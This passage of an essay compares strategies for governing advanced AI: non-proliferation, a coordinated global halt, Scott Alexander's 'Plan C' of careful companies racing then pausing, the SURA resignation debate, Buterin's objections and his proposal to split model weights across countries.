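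Non-proliferation is more practical than d/acc for a few years and for the largest models, because officials can watch a small number of chip factories more easily than they can protect every building. Non-proliferation gets harder as dangerous models become cheaper to train. If better algorithms alone halve the computation needed for training every nine months, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today will take about ten in ten years. A government would then have to inspect private offices, as Toner's comparison with uranium suggests, or rely on defences it should have started building earlier.

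### A coordinated halt

A coordinated halt would stop every country from training more powerful AI, including the countries that are ahead. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, calls the ability to do this "capability restraint". He thinks safe development depends on this ability, progress in safety research, and the ability to judge how dangerous a system is. He works at Anthropic but is giving his own views.

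The case for a halt is that it only has to prevent anyone from training a superintelligence, whereas d/acc has to defend against attacks that use viruses, software, drones or manipulation, as well as forms of attack nobody has thought of. If nobody trains a superintelligence, people don't have to guess how it would attack. Rivals also have more reason to agree to a halt than to a monopoly, because a halt doesn't give its strongest supporter control of the thing everyone else fears.

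People disagree about what would happen afterwards. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) thinks that regulating AI too much would do minuscule harm compared with regulating it too little, and that people would very probably restart AI development if AI was as valuable as its supporters believe. She compares the worry that they wouldn't to refusing to put out a burning man in case he never gets warm again.

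wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, replies that recent progress has depended on a huge and growing flow of investment. A pause would frighten investors, and without them AI would improve only as fast as chips did. This is a plausible account of a few bad years. But AI research has recovered from collapses in funding before, and a pause would leave today's useful models for companies to sell. The stronger claim, that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction, depends more on how one values the future than on how investors behave.

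A halt is harder to begin than d/acc because it needs agreement between governments, including China's, while a school can buy an air filter on its own. If governments could agree on a halt, it would do more in the first few years than any defence now under construction. It would not remove the dangers of models that people have already downloaded, and falling training costs would force inspectors to watch ever smaller data centres. Defenders would therefore need to use the halt to build defences, as Buterin intends with his own pause.

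### Plan C

Scott Alexander also prefers a global pause, which he calls Plan A. He doubts it will happen, so he wants to preserve Plan C, in which safety-minded companies race ahead, pause together at the critical point, and use their lead to make one system safe.

He defends this against a position he named SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". Its supporters think safety-minded companies should stop building superintelligence even if nobody else stops, and that their employees should resign and warn the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, summarises Alexander's argument that in a large share of the futures that go well, the pause failed but careful people were still in the lead, and that mass resignations would lose that chance.

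How much the careful companies would lose by quitting the race depends on how much a careful leader improves humanity's chance of survival. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a pause, and humanity has a 90% chance of surviving if it happens. Without a pause, suppose the chance of survival is 60% with a careful company in front and 40% without one. Staying in the race then gives a 66% chance of survival overall. If the careful companies all quit, they would have to raise the chance of a pause to 52% to do as well. But if a careful leader raises the chance of survival only from 40% to 45%, a 28% chance of a pause would be enough.

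The lead may be short. The leading open-weight models are only four to seven months behind in hacking, and Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable ones are Chinese. If making a superintelligence safe takes two years, the careful companies would have to release it before finishing that work or persuade governments to stop everyone else. Plan C is easier to start than d/acc because it needs no new law and resembles what some companies already do. But it seems unlikely to succeed without a quick solution to the safety problem or the halt that Alexander expects to fail.

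### Buterin's reply

In *Contra Scott on SURA*, published in November 2026 with "medium confidence", Buterin argues that Plan C amounts to an openly nationalist race. In both cases, people decide that powerful AI is dangerous and that they are the good guys, so they conclude that they should build it first. He thinks people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. If every company that considered itself careful followed Plan C, the result would be a race.

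He blames a change in the San Francisco Bay Area's AI community, which used to think in terms of large coalitions and now thinks in terms of small ones. He suggests that many conflicts are between people who all have good reason to believe they are right. A small group that forces its own idea of justice on everyone else may then be hard to tell apart from a selfish one.

EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) summarises Buterin's practical objections. Plan C assumes that people can make a superintelligence safe, that they can separate its safety from its abilities, and that the leader can keep control under great pressure. Companies might come to treat one another's weaker safeguards as threats, and keep narrowing the group they trust. He also complains that the leading companies' plans for sharing AI's wealth focus on their own countries and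 give people elsewhere no enforceable claim.

Alexander replied that he had never opposed cooperation. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes him as saying that his first choice is a mutual pause and his second is a pause among the most careful companies. He accepts that the second might fail, but he would not ask the better side to surrender after efforts to reach a deal had failed, any more than he would ask Ukrainians to desert their army because war is evil.

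Pace instead imagines drug cartels arming to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens arming itself to overthrow the government first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. If the government stops the cartels, Pace asks, should it reward the citizens or arrest them too? Much of the disagreement lies in what the two comparisons assume. Ukraine can't end the war by laying down its arms, while Pace's government can stop both groups. The more likely a government is to restrain the AI companies, the stronger Pace's position is relative to Alexander's.

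In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes a middle course between them. A company could stop training more powerful models, move its researchers to safety work and products, and resume training if nobody else paused. It would give up much less than by quitting for good, and it could define the pause to suit its own teams. But with a lead of four to seven months, it couldn't wait very long for others to follow. Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander that people should prepare for a world without a pause, but tentatively expects moderate forms of SURA to help even then.

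Buterin's alternative combines open models, widely shared defensive tools, cryptographic checks and cross-border oversight, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026). He presents SURA as one option for people who think their work on advanced AI is too dangerous, and also suggests less confrontational ones, such as leaving quietly or working only on projects that benefit society.

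He separately suggests a "transparent sandbox" for the most powerful models, which would keep parts of a model's weights in different countries. If three countries each held a third of a model, none could run it alone, and a thief would have to break into all three. This deals with Plan C's greatest weakness, that everyone must trust one company. But developers normally train a model as a whole, so the countries would have to make sure nobody kept a complete copy. They would also have to agree on who could use the model and for what, much as they would have to agree on a pause.

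Buterin's sympathy for open-weight developers is harder to reconcile with his hardware pause. During a pause, people could keep running downloaded models on any hardware that doesn't need the three signatures. If a model is dangerous enough to justify shutting down 99% of the world's computing power, its developer would have to withhold the weights before the pause began.
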